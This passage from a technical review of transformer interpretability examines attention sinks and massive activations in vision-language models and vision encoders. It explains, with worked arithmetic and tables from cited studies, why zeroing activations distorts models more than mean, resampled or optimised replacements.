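To spike, an image token instead needs to have the right direction when it reaches a later layer, and the text sink helps preserve that direction. Once the text sink has formed, the image token that will spike directs 51 to 79% of its attention to the sink in all but one of the models. When Ngnawé and colleagues blocked this attention, the visual spike disappeared on 75 to 100% of the images that had one, except in InternVL3.5-38B, where it disappeared on two of only three such images.

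Blocking worked by redirecting the token's attention from the text sink to other image tokens, whose value vectors were 1.9 to 6.5 times as long as the sink's. Their contributions overwrote the token's state before it reached the layer that writes the spike. The text sink therefore need not contribute any content to the spike, and attention to it mostly leaves the token's state unchanged.

### Which image tokens can spike

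The candidates are already visible at the language model's input, long before the spike forms. For image token x_i, let m be the mean of all the other image tokens. The team defined the token's shared part as

p_i = x_i · m / ‖m‖ = ‖x_i‖ cos(x_i, m)

This measure is small for a token that has a low norm or points away from the rest of the image. The token that later spiked was in the lowest tenth on 43 to 97% of spiking images, depending on the model, compared with 10% by chance. In InternVL3.5-38B, it was in the lowest tenth on all five spiking images.

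Many outliers that arise inside the language model start with unusually low norms. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the spike token began in the lowest-norm tenth of image tokens on 97% of images that produced a spike. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Pixtral-12B it never did, and its direction distinguished it from other tokens instead. A rule that removes the highest-norm visual tokens at the input would miss most of these future outliers.

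Kang and colleagues observed that visual sinks usually lie over background. Ngnawé and colleagues likewise found 73 to 93% of spike tokens outside any labelled object, but background makes up 60 to 75% of all tokens in these images. Among tokens in the lowest tenth by shared part, knowing which ones are background adds little in most models.

The final choice among the candidate tokens happens late. When the vectors of the future spike token and another token were swapped at the language model's input, the spike moved to the other position on 11 to 100% of images, depending on the model. When they were swapped one layer before the spike forms, it moved on 63 to 100% of images. Neither swap worked on the three images available for InternVL3.5-38B.

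In one location experiment, which resembles an ablation, the team scaled all the tokens in one quarter of the image to a tenth of their length before they entered the language model. Across six models, the spike then occurred in that quarter for 33 to 79% of spiking images, compared with 9 to 19% without the scaling. Shrinking tokens to weaken their influence may therefore create a massive activation in the tokens being tested. Filling every image position with zeros produced no spike, so the effect probably depends on the contrast between the shrunken tokens and the rest of the image.

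### Detecting sinks from their keys

A detector based on massive activations can miss sinks that have none. Zhang and colleagues define sinks by the attention they receive. They compared how well a token's norm and five other features identify sinks, using ten models and V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images. In seven of the models, sinks received more than 15% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest.

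The table gives each feature's mean and lowest AUC over these seven models. AUC is the chance that the feature ranks a randomly chosen sink above a randomly chosen ordinary image token, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Feature taken as a sign of a sink | Mean AUC (%) | Lowest AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long token vector (hidden norm) | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Short value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Short key vector | 77.4 | 49.0 |
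| Attention scores that vary little between question tokens | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Key similar to the text sink's key | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| The same similarity after centring | 99.9 | 99.0 |

The best detector measures whether an image token's key k_j points in the same direction as the text sink's key k_text:

c_j = cos(k_j − k̄, k_text − k̄)

where k̄ is the average key of the image tokens. Subtracting k̄ removes any offset that all the image keys share. The score makes sense as a test for sinks because queries that match the text sink's key will also match any image key that points the same way. As a causal check, copying the text sink's key to eight random image tokens gave them 91 to 97% of the attention on the image in the four models tested.

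Hidden norm identifies sink tokens well in the Qwen3-based models but fails in two of the three Gemma-4 models. In most Gemma-4 layers, a token can attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, although their norms are never more than twice the median. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images enough to bring the earlier text within the window, attention on the strongest image token fell to between a third and a fifth of its former level. Selecting tokens by norm would miss these image sinks, even though they supply most of the attention output in their layers.

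A high AUC does not guarantee that the top-ranked tokens are sinks. Gemma-4-E2B has about 1,080 image tokens, so even with an AUC of 99%, about 11 ordinary tokens rank above each sink on average. An image contains fewer than three sinks on average. Removing as many top-ranked tokens as there are sinks would give a set in which only 7% of the tokens are sinks, compared with 99% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Hidden norm has the same problem in Pixtral-12B. Its AUC rounds to 100%, but some tokens at the image border always rank above the one real sink.

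### Backbone and visual adaptation

Zhang and colleagues argue that the language model largely determines whether a multimodal model has visual sinks. Their clearest evidence comes from two models with the same vision encoder. Sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B, which uses Qwen2.5, and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses Qwen3. Model size also mattered, as the share was 66% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 12% in Qwen3-VL-2B.

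Ngnawé and colleagues give more weight to visual adaptation, meaning the encoder, the connector and all the training that turns a text-only model into a multimodal one. The text-only model supplies a layer that can write the spike, and adaptation determines whether any image token reaches that layer with the right alignment. When the text-only Qwen3-8B was run on the visual tokens from Qwen3-VL-8B's connector, it did not spike on any of 150 images. When it was instead given the adapted model's state at the input to layer 16, it spiked on the same token as the adapted model in all 13 images where that model had a spike. The text-only model could therefore already write the spike, but its earlier layers did not align an image token with the layer that writes it.

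Adaptation can also prevent spikes. LLaVA-OneVision-7B never spiked, but the text-only model it was built on, Qwen2-7B, spiked on 85% of images when it received the same visual tokens.

The team tried to predict spiking from the text-only models alone. On 13 of them, two rules perfectly separated the spiking from the non-spiking cases. One used how late the text sink forms, and the other used how large a value the middle layers can write. Both rules then predicted that InternVL3-14B, a model outside the original set, would spike, but it did not spike on any of 300 images.

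The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. In the census, models that shared a backbone always fell on the same side of the split, as Zhang's team would expect. But their spike rates differed by up to 87 percentage points, and the failed prediction shows that a suitable backbone is not enough. The InternVL comparison is inconclusive because the two models may differ in training as well as backbone. The Qwen2.5 family also includes a model with outliers, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which spiked on 52% of images.

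The papers also measure sinks differently. Zhang's team found an average of 3.9 sinks per image in Qwen3-VL-8B, while Ngnawé's team found a sink on only 10% of images in the same model family and size. Zhang's team set the threshold at 100 times the uniform share, which is about 3% of the attention on the image at V*'s roughly 3,300 tokens per image. Ngnawé's team required 30% and used smaller images of 256 tokens each. Whether a model is reported to have sinks can therefore depend on the threshold and image size as much as on the model.

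### When the image changes

The causal mask prevents a question that follows the image from affecting which image tokens spike, though changing the image can affect this a great deal.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested each of the ten spiking models on 200 questions, altering the images with six common corruptions: two kinds of noise, blur, JPEG compression, higher brightness and lower contrast. In the resulting 12,000 comparisons, corruption created a spike in 3,152 cases and removed one in 476. About half of the clean inputs already had a spike, so corruption created one in roughly half of the inputs that had none and removed one in about 8% of the inputs that had one. Most of the corruptions were severe, such as JPEG compression at quality 10, so milder ones may have less effect. The fifteen models without spikes still formed none under Gaussian noise.

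The share of images with a spike can barely change even when many inputs gain or lose one. In Qwen3-VL-32B, higher brightness lowered the share only from 41% to 39%, but 39 questions gained a spike and 43 lost one. Among inputs with a spike both before and after corruption, the spike moved to a different token in 85 to 100% of cases in the three spiking Qwen3-VL models, but in only 2 to 20% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Pixtral-12B. Answers to yes-or-no questions stayed the same on 73.5 to 96.5% of the corrupted inputs, so stable answers do not show that the outliers stayed in place. Deliberate perturbations of at most one intensity level per pixel could also create or remove spikes in nine of the ten models.

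In the team's tests, switching between two software implementations of attention that differ only in numerical detail caused up to 35 of 200 inputs per model to gain or lose a spike, even though the images stayed the same. An experimenter who finds the outliers with one implementation and runs the ablation with the other could therefore target some tokens that are no longer outliers.

Corrupting the images causes the same problem on a larger scale. An experimenter might select the spike tokens on clean images, corrupt the images, and then remove those tokens to test whether spikes matter for robustness. In the Qwen3-VL models, most of the removed tokens would be ordinary ones, and the new outliers would remain. Finding no effect would then be weak evidence about the role of spikes. To avoid this, the experimenter has to detect the outliers again on each corrupted image and check after the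 ablation that no new ones have formed elsewhere.

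## Why a zero vector disrupts a transformer

A transformer processes a vector of zeros like any other vector. Attention still computes a score for a zeroed token, and normalisation rescales whatever is left of a vector to a standard size. These side effects are small for most tokens, but for a sink or a token with a massive activation, they can disrupt the model more than the loss of the token's content does.

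### Attention without its sink

Suppose a query gives 100 patches a score of 0 and one sink a score of 6. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The sink contributes e⁶, or about 403, and the patches contribute 1 each, or 100 in total. The sink receives 403/503 of the attention, or 80%, and the patches share the other 20%. If zeroing drops the sink's score to 0, all 101 tokens have equal weight and the patches' total share rises to 99%.

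If the sink's value vector is close to zero, nearly all of the attention output comes from the patches both before and after the change. The patches' weights keep the same proportions, so the output keeps its direction but becomes about five times as long. More generally, losing a sink that held a fraction a of the attention multiplies the remaining weights by about 1/(1 − a), which is 2 for a sink with 50% and 10 for a sink with 90%. Deleting the token has almost the same effect, since the patches' share then rises to 100%.

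*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) cites research that found unusually short value vectors at sink tokens. But some sinks contribute to the output. Sun and colleagues split a token's attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from the sinks and the rest. The sinks' part was nearly identical for every later token and very similar across inputs, so it works like the constant b in Wx + b. Zeroing such a sink removes this constant and also enlarges the contribution of the other tokens.

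The fivefold increase also depends on where the scores lie relative to zero. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a sink at 1 and patches at −5 also give the sink 80% of the attention. Zeroing this sink lowers its score only to 0, still five above the patches, so it remains a sink with e⁵/(e⁵ + 100), or 60%, of the attention. The patches' share doubles instead of growing fivefold. This case may be closer to real language models, because Sun and colleagues found that ordinary tokens often had negative scores while tokens with massive activations had slightly positive ones.

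### Normalisation after an outlier is removed

An experimenter may instead zero only the massive coordinate and leave the rest of the token alone. Root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation divides every coordinate by the vector's root mean square. For a vector with 999 entries of size 1 and one of size 100, the divisor is

√((999 + 10,000)/1,000) ≈ 3.32

so the ordinary entries become 0.30 and the large one 30.2. With the large entry set to zero, the divisor falls to about 1 and the ordinary entries stay at 1. They are now 3.3 times as large as they were, although the experimenter changed only one number.

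Removing the large entry, which made up 91% of the squared length, also turns the normalised vector by about 72°. The token's key is a linear function of this vector, so it may no longer match the queries that made the token a sink. In a gated MLP, which multiplies two functions of its input, the contribution of the small coordinates can grow by a factor of about 11 (3.3²).

Real outliers can be more extreme. The two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B average 2,557 and −1,507, in a vector of 4,096 coordinates. These two alone raise the divisor to about 46, which shrinks a typical coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the result of normalisation as a sparse vector that is nearly constant across tokens with massive activations. Zeroing those activations removes the suppression, so later layers receive the other coordinates at a larger size than they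 normally would from this token.

Normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can reduce the outlier's own contribution, as Lappe and Giese found for registers in giant DINOv2. The weight does not prevent the divisor from enlarging the other coordinates.

### What becomes of an all-zero token

Layer normalisation computes

LN(x)_i = g_i (x_i − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + b_i

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's coordinates, g and b are learned, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every x_i is zero, the fraction is zero and the output is b. A zeroed token therefore reaches the attention step as the learned bias vector, which is the same for every image but is not blank. It has a key and a value computed from b. Training shaped b as an offset for ordinary vectors, not as a token in its own right, so whether its key attracts attention is an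 accident of the weights.

RMS normalisation has no b:

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i/√(mean of x² + ε)

Here, a zero vector stays zero. If the attention step has no bias terms either, the token's query, key and value are all zero. Because its key is zero, its attention score from every other token is exactly 0, and because its value is zero, it adds nothing to their output. Its zero query also gives a score of 0 to every token it can attend to, so it receives the plain average of their values. The layer adds this average to the token's zero vector, and the normalisation before the MLP scales the result up to standard size, however small it was. The token is a full-sized vector again within one layer, unless the experimenter keeps zeroing it, as Parodi and colleagues did.

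CLIP's image encoder uses layer normalisation, while LLaMA2 and models derived from it, including the Vicuna model in LLaVA-1.5, use RMS normalisation, so zeroing an image token in the encoder is a different intervention from zeroing the same token in the language model.

### How the error spreads

A single zeroed sink affects every token that attended to it. Suppose a patch token has a length of 10 and normally receives an attention output of length 1 at right angles to it. That output turns the token by about 6°, but an output five times as long turns it by about 27°. The MLP then processes a vector that may point in a direction that was rare in training. The residual stream carries the changes to the attention and MLP outputs to the next layer, where the patches' keys and queries come from altered vectors, so attention between ordinary patches also changes.

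The sink is also missing from that next layer, which adds a new error to the inherited one. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so zeroing them once at layer 2 removes them from most of the network unless a later layer writes them again.

Parodi and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far attention patterns in the small DINOv3 model moved from normal. At the last layer, the divergence was 0.18 with zeroed registers and 0.001 with registers set to their means. The final patch vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with their normal versions after zeroing and 0.999 after mean replacement. These figures are consistent with a spreading error, but they do not show how far the effect of one edit spreads, because the team overwrote the registers after nearly every block. The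 last-layer figures therefore include the direct effect of registers zeroed just before that layer.

### Why the mean does less damage to a constant outlier

Let an activation have mean μ and standard deviation σ across inputs. The expected squared difference between the real value and its replacement is

- σ² + μ² for zero
- σ² for the mean
- 2σ² for the value from another, randomly chosen input

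The table applies these formulas to the averages and standard deviations that Sun and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B. Each error is the square root of the expected squared difference.

| Activation | Mean ± standard deviation | Error with zero | Error with mean | Error with another input's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 2,561 | 141 | 199 |
| Of median size | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

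The three replacements are about equally far from the real value of a median-sized activation, but for the massive activation, zero is 18 times as far from the real value as the mean is. Using the mean keeps the normalisation divisor close to its usual value, which also keeps the token's key and attention score close to theirs and prevents most of the errors that would otherwise follow.

Even the remaining error of 141 probably overstates the disturbance. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the large coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. If they all rise by 5%, normalisation cancels most of the rise and makes the small coordinates about 5% smaller.

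Mean replacement loses its advantage over zeroing when a token's content varies from image to image. Parodi and colleagues found that replacing the CLS token with its mean reduced classification accuracy to chance, as zeroing did. Their classifier uses only the CLS token, so any constant would have had the same effect.

From the arithmetic, we can predict a large internal change when massive activations are zeroed, but not how much performance will suffer. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated Sun and colleagues' intervention on more language models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table gives WikiText perplexity for six of them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

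| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse. Damage tended to be worse in models where massive activations rose quickly in the first layers, stayed flat and fell quickly at the end, with exceptions such as Gemma-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest activations grow in several steps across the middle layers. Later layers may therefore restore much of what zeroing removes at the first step, though the team did not test this.

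### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from replacing a value into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the original value carried about the input. Spoofing is the effect of misleading information in the new value. This information can make the network treat one input as another, or it can be inconsistent with the activations left intact and produce a state that no training input produced. The missing sink and the enlarged coordinates are examples of this second form of spoofing.

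Any replacement that does not depend on the input deletes everything the component conveyed about it. If one such replacement does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

where g(a) is the average loss when the model runs with the component fixed at a, measured against the original model's output. No other input-independent replacement can do better, even a random one. The expected damage of a random replacement is an average of g over the values it can take, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which finds a* only approximately.

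They tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling (using the value from another input) and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, about 89% of a typical component's apparent importance under zero-ablation came from spoofing, as did about two thirds under mean ablation.

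The result is for heads and MLP blocks in a small text model, so the percentages may be very different for high-norm image tokens. The best constant also depends on the test inputs. If every test image shows a dog, a constant can supply "dog" and make a component that recognises dogs look unnecessary. Optimal ablation also doesn't remove spoofing completely, because every possible value of a component may convey something to later layers.

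### Which components look important

The choice of replacement can also change how components rank by importance. As a benchmark, Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Zeroing therefore does more than inflate every component's importance by the same factor.

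*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studies a related choice, how to corrupt the prompt in activation patching. In this method, the experimenter runs a model on a corrupted prompt, copies in one component's activation from the original prompt, and checks whether the right answer returns. Zhang and Nanda either added random noise to the vectors of key words or swapped those words for similar ones. In GPT-2 XL, the results with noise peaked around layer 16, suggesting that the model recalls facts mainly there. With word swaps, the peak was barely visible, and across their settings it was two to five times lower. In GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different attention heads as important for the task of naming the recipient.

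Zhang and Nanda's tests suggest that noise damaged the mechanism as well as removing information. Some heads in GPT-2 small copy the recipient's name to the output, and on normal prompts they gave it 58% of their attention. After a word swap, the pattern was the same with the two names exchanged. Noise split the attention between the names, at 26% and 21%. An earlier group of heads guides the copying heads. Restoring that group brought back the model's full preference for the right name after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They extend the concern to ablation in general, although they did not compare zero ablation with mean ablation.

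In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give advice based on their experience with these methods. They consider replacing an activation with its mean "slightly more principled" than replacing it with zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they generally prefer activations from a related real input. Such a swap tests only what differs between the two inputs, so exchanging a token between two photographs of dogs cannot show whether the token carries the information "dog".

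They also describe an error in the opposite direction. Some language models have backup heads, which take over when another head is disabled. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the disabled head looked far less important than it was. A better replacement value does not solve this problem, because the backup can respond to any loss of the original signal.

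### Faults of means and resampled values

A mean can itself be a vector that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small network that happens to show this well. It has three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

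and it assigns an input to class A if their sum is positive. The two natural class-A vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), score 0.25 and 0.5. Their mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores 0, so the network does not recognise the average of two class-A vectors as class A.

Grant and colleagues built the network to demonstrate a different danger, which is that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network never normally uses. They took the class-B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) and added the difference between the two class means, which gave (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then chose class A, as expected, but the whole score came from u₃, which is zero for every natural input.

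Resampling can break correlations even when each inserted value comes from real data. Suppose the natural vectors fill a circle of radius r, and an experimenter takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies outside the circle, 1.41r from the centre. Resampling whole tokens can also break relations between them that the network relies on, if each token comes from a different image. Mean replacement removes such relations too, because every token becomes constant.

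Moving an activation h outside its natural distribution is not always harmful. If the next weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, the change does not affect that step's output, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues also stress that harm depends on the claim under test, and they could not offer a general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can serve that purpose. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on all unaltered test prompts. They could then switch the pathways off to see exactly which successful interventions depended on them. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation identified these interventions with an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46, which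 is worse than guessing. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations at the point of insertion than the others were.

Liu and Chen got better results by checking later layers. They forced neurons there to stay within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unnatural.

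In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In a grammar task on Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for interventions that the researchers optimised without letting them use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These rates do not carry over to ablation, because the interventions are designed to produce a chosen answer. An experimenter could still apply the same check to ablation by replacing a token with its mean and then looking for neurons in later layers that leave their normal ranges.

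## Replacement experiments in vision encoders

### Massive activations in CLIP

Sun and colleagues made the earliest comparison of zeros with other values inside a vision encoder when they repeated their LLaMA2-7B test on CLIP's ViT-Large. Massive activations first appear in this model at layer 13, just past the middle of the network, and there are fewer than four per image. They always occupy the same few coordinates, but they appear in different patch tokens from image to image. Their values stayed close to the average across 1,000 images.

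The team overwrote the two largest activations at layer 13, let the later layers run normally, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. A zero-shot test predicts the category whose name has the vector most similar to the image's, so it has no trained classifier that could adapt to the change. Accuracy dropped significantly when the two activations were set to zero and barely changed when they were set to their means. LLaMA2-13B showed the same pattern on the five text tasks, where its average accuracy was 71.94% before the edit, 37.50% with zeros and 71.92% with means.

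Both replacements are constants, so lost information can't explain why zero does more damage. But the edits left the affected tokens' other coordinates unchanged, including the smaller ones in which a probe might find global information. The experiment shows that CLIP depends on the large constant part of these tokens and does not test the other coordinates.

Some encoders have no massive activations to replace. Sun and colleagues found none in the ViT-Large version of MAE, a method that trains an encoder to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Coordinate 927 was large there, but about equally so in every token. Zeroing it would change every token at once, so an experimenter could not attribute the result to any particular one.

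### Registers fixed at their means

A learned register token has a fixed place in the sequence and is present throughout training, whereas high-norm patch tokens emerge only in later layers, at positions that depend on the image. A result about one may therefore not apply to the other, even though registers take over the role of high-norm patches in models trained with registers.

Sun and colleagues ran a separate test on versions of DINOv2 with four registers. In the giant version, massive activations appeared only in the third register, which also received most of the CLS token's attention in the last layer. The team replaced all four registers at the output of every layer with their means over 10,000 training images and measured ImageNet accuracy.

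| DINOv2 with registers | Original accuracy (%) | Registers fixed at their means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Base | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Large | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Giant | 87.0 | 87.0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that registers work as learned biases, since a constant register supplies the same keys and values to attention for every image. They present this as an alternative to Darcet and colleagues' hypothesis that registers collect global information. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations. Registers do hold information about the image, since a probe can identify an aircraft model from a single register, but ImageNet accuracy could survive the loss of that information if the CLS token and the patches also hold it. The test also didn't include zeroing the registers, so it could not show whether that would do the kind of damage seen in CLIP.

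### Models that tolerate zeroing

Zeroing massive activations does not always cause a collapse. In a 2025 re-examination of text models, Owen and colleagues found that the damage ranged from enormous in Mistral-7B to slight in Phi-4. It was smaller still in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, where perplexity changed by at most 0.15 on any of three text collections. None of these three models has a gated MLP, but Falcon-7B also lacks one, and its WikiText perplexity rose tenfold. Models from the same family can also differ. In Gemma-3, zeroing raised WikiText perplexity from 6.88 to 172.25 in the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

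Setting the massive activations to their means changed WikiText perplexity by no more than 0.02 in any model, whether or not the model collapsed when they were set to zero. How well a model tolerates zeros is therefore a poor guide to whether its massive activations carry information about the input, and the drop in CLIP does not predict how another encoder will respond.

Later work on language models supports interpreting massive activations as biases. According to *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, these activations keep a token's hidden vector nearly constant across layers and so act like extra model parameters. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that attention sinks can return even with massive activations fully suppressed, if the experimenter also removes the sink token's value vector. Zeroing a massive coordinate therefore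 does not guarantee that the sink is removed.

### Four ways to overwrite a register

Parodi and colleagues added the zero condition missing from the register test and two other replacements. They used DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four. They tested each encoder in two 12-layer sizes, ViT-Small (21 million parameters, vectors of 384 numbers) and ViT-Base (86 million parameters, vectors of 768 numbers).

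The team overwrote all four registers after every layer from the second onward, using zeros, means, matched noise or the cross-image shuffle. This erased any image information a register picked up in one of these layers before other tokens could attend to it in the next. The test is therefore stricter than an edit at a single layer, after which the registers could pick up new information.

The team evaluated the frozen encoder's final vectors on four tasks. For classification, a linear classifier trained on 40,000 images and tested on 10,000 assigned the CLS token to one of 1,000 ImageNet categories. For retrieval, the CLS token of one altered view of an image had to be closest to that of another view of the same image. The correspondence task was to match patches between two views of an image, with an error of one patch allowed. For segmentation, a linear classifier assigned each patch token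 to one of 21 classes. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

The table gives the ViT-Small results for the two models with registers. The cosine rows compare each final patch vector with its normal version.

| Model and measure | Registers unchanged | Zeros | Mean | Matched noise | Another image's registers |
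|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, classification (%) | 67.3 | 48.4 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| DINOv2, correspondence (%) | 69.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2, segmentation (%) | 71.3 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| DINOv2, patch cosine similarity | 1.000 | 0.605 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3, classification (%) | 62.0 | 25.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| DINOv3, correspondence (%) | 78.9 | 57.8 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
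| DINOv3, segmentation (%) | 78.5 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3, patch cosine similarity | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Zeroing DINOv3's registers cut its classification accuracy by more than half and its segmentation score by more than a third, but none of the other three replacements changed any score by more than 0.6 percentage points. Zeroing alone would therefore overstate how much the encoder relies on the registers' content. The shuffle is the strongest evidence of this, because it supplied real register vectors with the wrong content, and the encoder still classified, matched and segmented images about as well as before.

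Parodi and colleagues conclude that the encoders need plausible register activations but not the exact values for each image. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the encoders need only the average register vector. The noise and the shuffled registers both scatter around the same average that the mean replacement inserts, so the three harmless replacements share that average and only zero lacks it. Estimating the average takes little data, since calculating it from 100 images instead of 5,000 changed classification by at most 0.1 points. The replacements did not include a random vector with the length of a real register, which would have shown whether length alone is enough.

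The ViT-Base models gave similar results. Zeroing cut classification from 73.3% to 36.8% in DINOv3 and from 74.5% to 55.2% in DINOv2 with registers, while the other replacements gave 73.4% in DINOv3 and 74.3% to 74.7% in DINOv2. Segmentation in DINOv3 dropped from 83.4% to 59.6% with zeroing and stayed at 83.3% or above with the other replacements. The largest loss from any replacement other than zeroing was 0.8 points, in correspondence.

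### How much each replacement changed

In DINOv2 with registers, giving each image another image's registers had no consistent effect on the tasks. This was not because the replacement changed almost nothing, since it lowered the cosine similarity of the patch vectors to 0.952, a rotation of about 18°. The same replacement in DINOv3 gave 0.998, or less than 4°. Zeroing the registers rotated the patch vectors by more than 50° in both models.

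The DINOv3 result is the weaker evidence of the two, even though it shows a larger difference between replacing registers with zeros and replacing them with other values. Shuffling registers between images tests dependence on their content only to the extent that the content differs, and the small change in the patches suggests that DINOv3's registers may differ little from image to image.

Cosine similarity may also understate the change in DINOv3. Parodi and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the patch vectors, which is roughly the number of directions needed to describe the patches of one image. The median was 13.5 in DINOv2 without registers, 8.7 in DINOv2 with registers and 4.0 in DINOv3. A low value means the patches largely share a few directions, and a large shared component can keep the cosine high while smaller details change. They associate the lower rank with registers,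 but DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in patch size, position encoding and training method.

Replacement with zeros also changed attention patterns much more than replacement with means. In DINOv2 with registers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from normal attention at the last layer was 0.144 with zeros and 0.005 with means. For ViT-Base, the corresponding figures were 0.232 and 0.009 in DINOv2 with registers, and 0.183 and 0.002 in DINOv3. The divergence was zero at the first layer and grew with depth.

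### What the controls can detect

Zeroing four random patch tokens instead of the four registers lowered classification accuracy by at most 1.0 points in the ViT-Small models and 2.3 points in the ViT-Base models, so a vector of zeros is not destructive at every position. Position matters because other tokens rely on registers much more than on a typical patch. In the last layer of the small DINOv3 model, the CLS token gave 29.1% of its attention to the four registers, whereas four patches make up only 2% of the 196 in its grid. The control provides little evidence about high-norm patch tokens, because four randomly chosen patches would seldom include one even in a model that has them.

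A second control tested whether mean replacement can reveal a loss of image-specific content. Fixing the CLS token at its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, so the method can detect such a loss in principle. But this is an easy case, because the classifier reads only that token. A harder control would replace a token whose content reaches the classifier only through other tokens, such as a register.

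The damage from zeroing also depends on how the task uses the encoder's output. In DINOv2 with registers, zeroing lowered the classification score by 18.9 points but the retrieval score by only 0.6. Both views in a retrieval test go through the same zeroed network, so any shift they share partly cancels when the test compares them. The shift does not cancel this way for a linear classifier trained on normal vectors, but Parodi and colleagues do not specify whether they trained theirs on normal or altered ones. Retrieval may also be the easier task, as DINOv2 without registers scores 99.7% on it. The team reports the other replacements only for classification, correspondence and segmentation.

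Zeroing one register at a time did little damage. For the ViT-Base version of DINOv3, the supplement by Parodi and colleagues reports losses of 0.9 to 1.7 points for single registers, which add up to 5.2, whereas zeroing all four together lowered performance by 36.5 points. In DINOv2-Base, a single register received 23.5% of the CLS token's attention in the last layer, yet zeroing any one register caused a loss of at most 1.1 points, compared with 19.3 for all four. The remaining registers can apparently compensate for a missing one. An experimenter might therefore conclude that registers are unimportant or indispensable, depending on whether they were zeroed singly or together. Neither test shows whether the registers' image-specific content matters.

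### Zeroing the CLS token

Parodi and colleagues also argue that registers keep patch tokens from depending on the CLS token. In their experiments, zeroing the CLS token lowered segmentation in the small DINOv2 model from 70.8% to 33.7% without registers, but only from 71.3% to 70.7% with them, and had no effect on it in DINOv3. The score for matching points between pairs of real photographs fell by 22.9 points in DINOv2 without registers and changed by at most 0.5 points in the two models with them.

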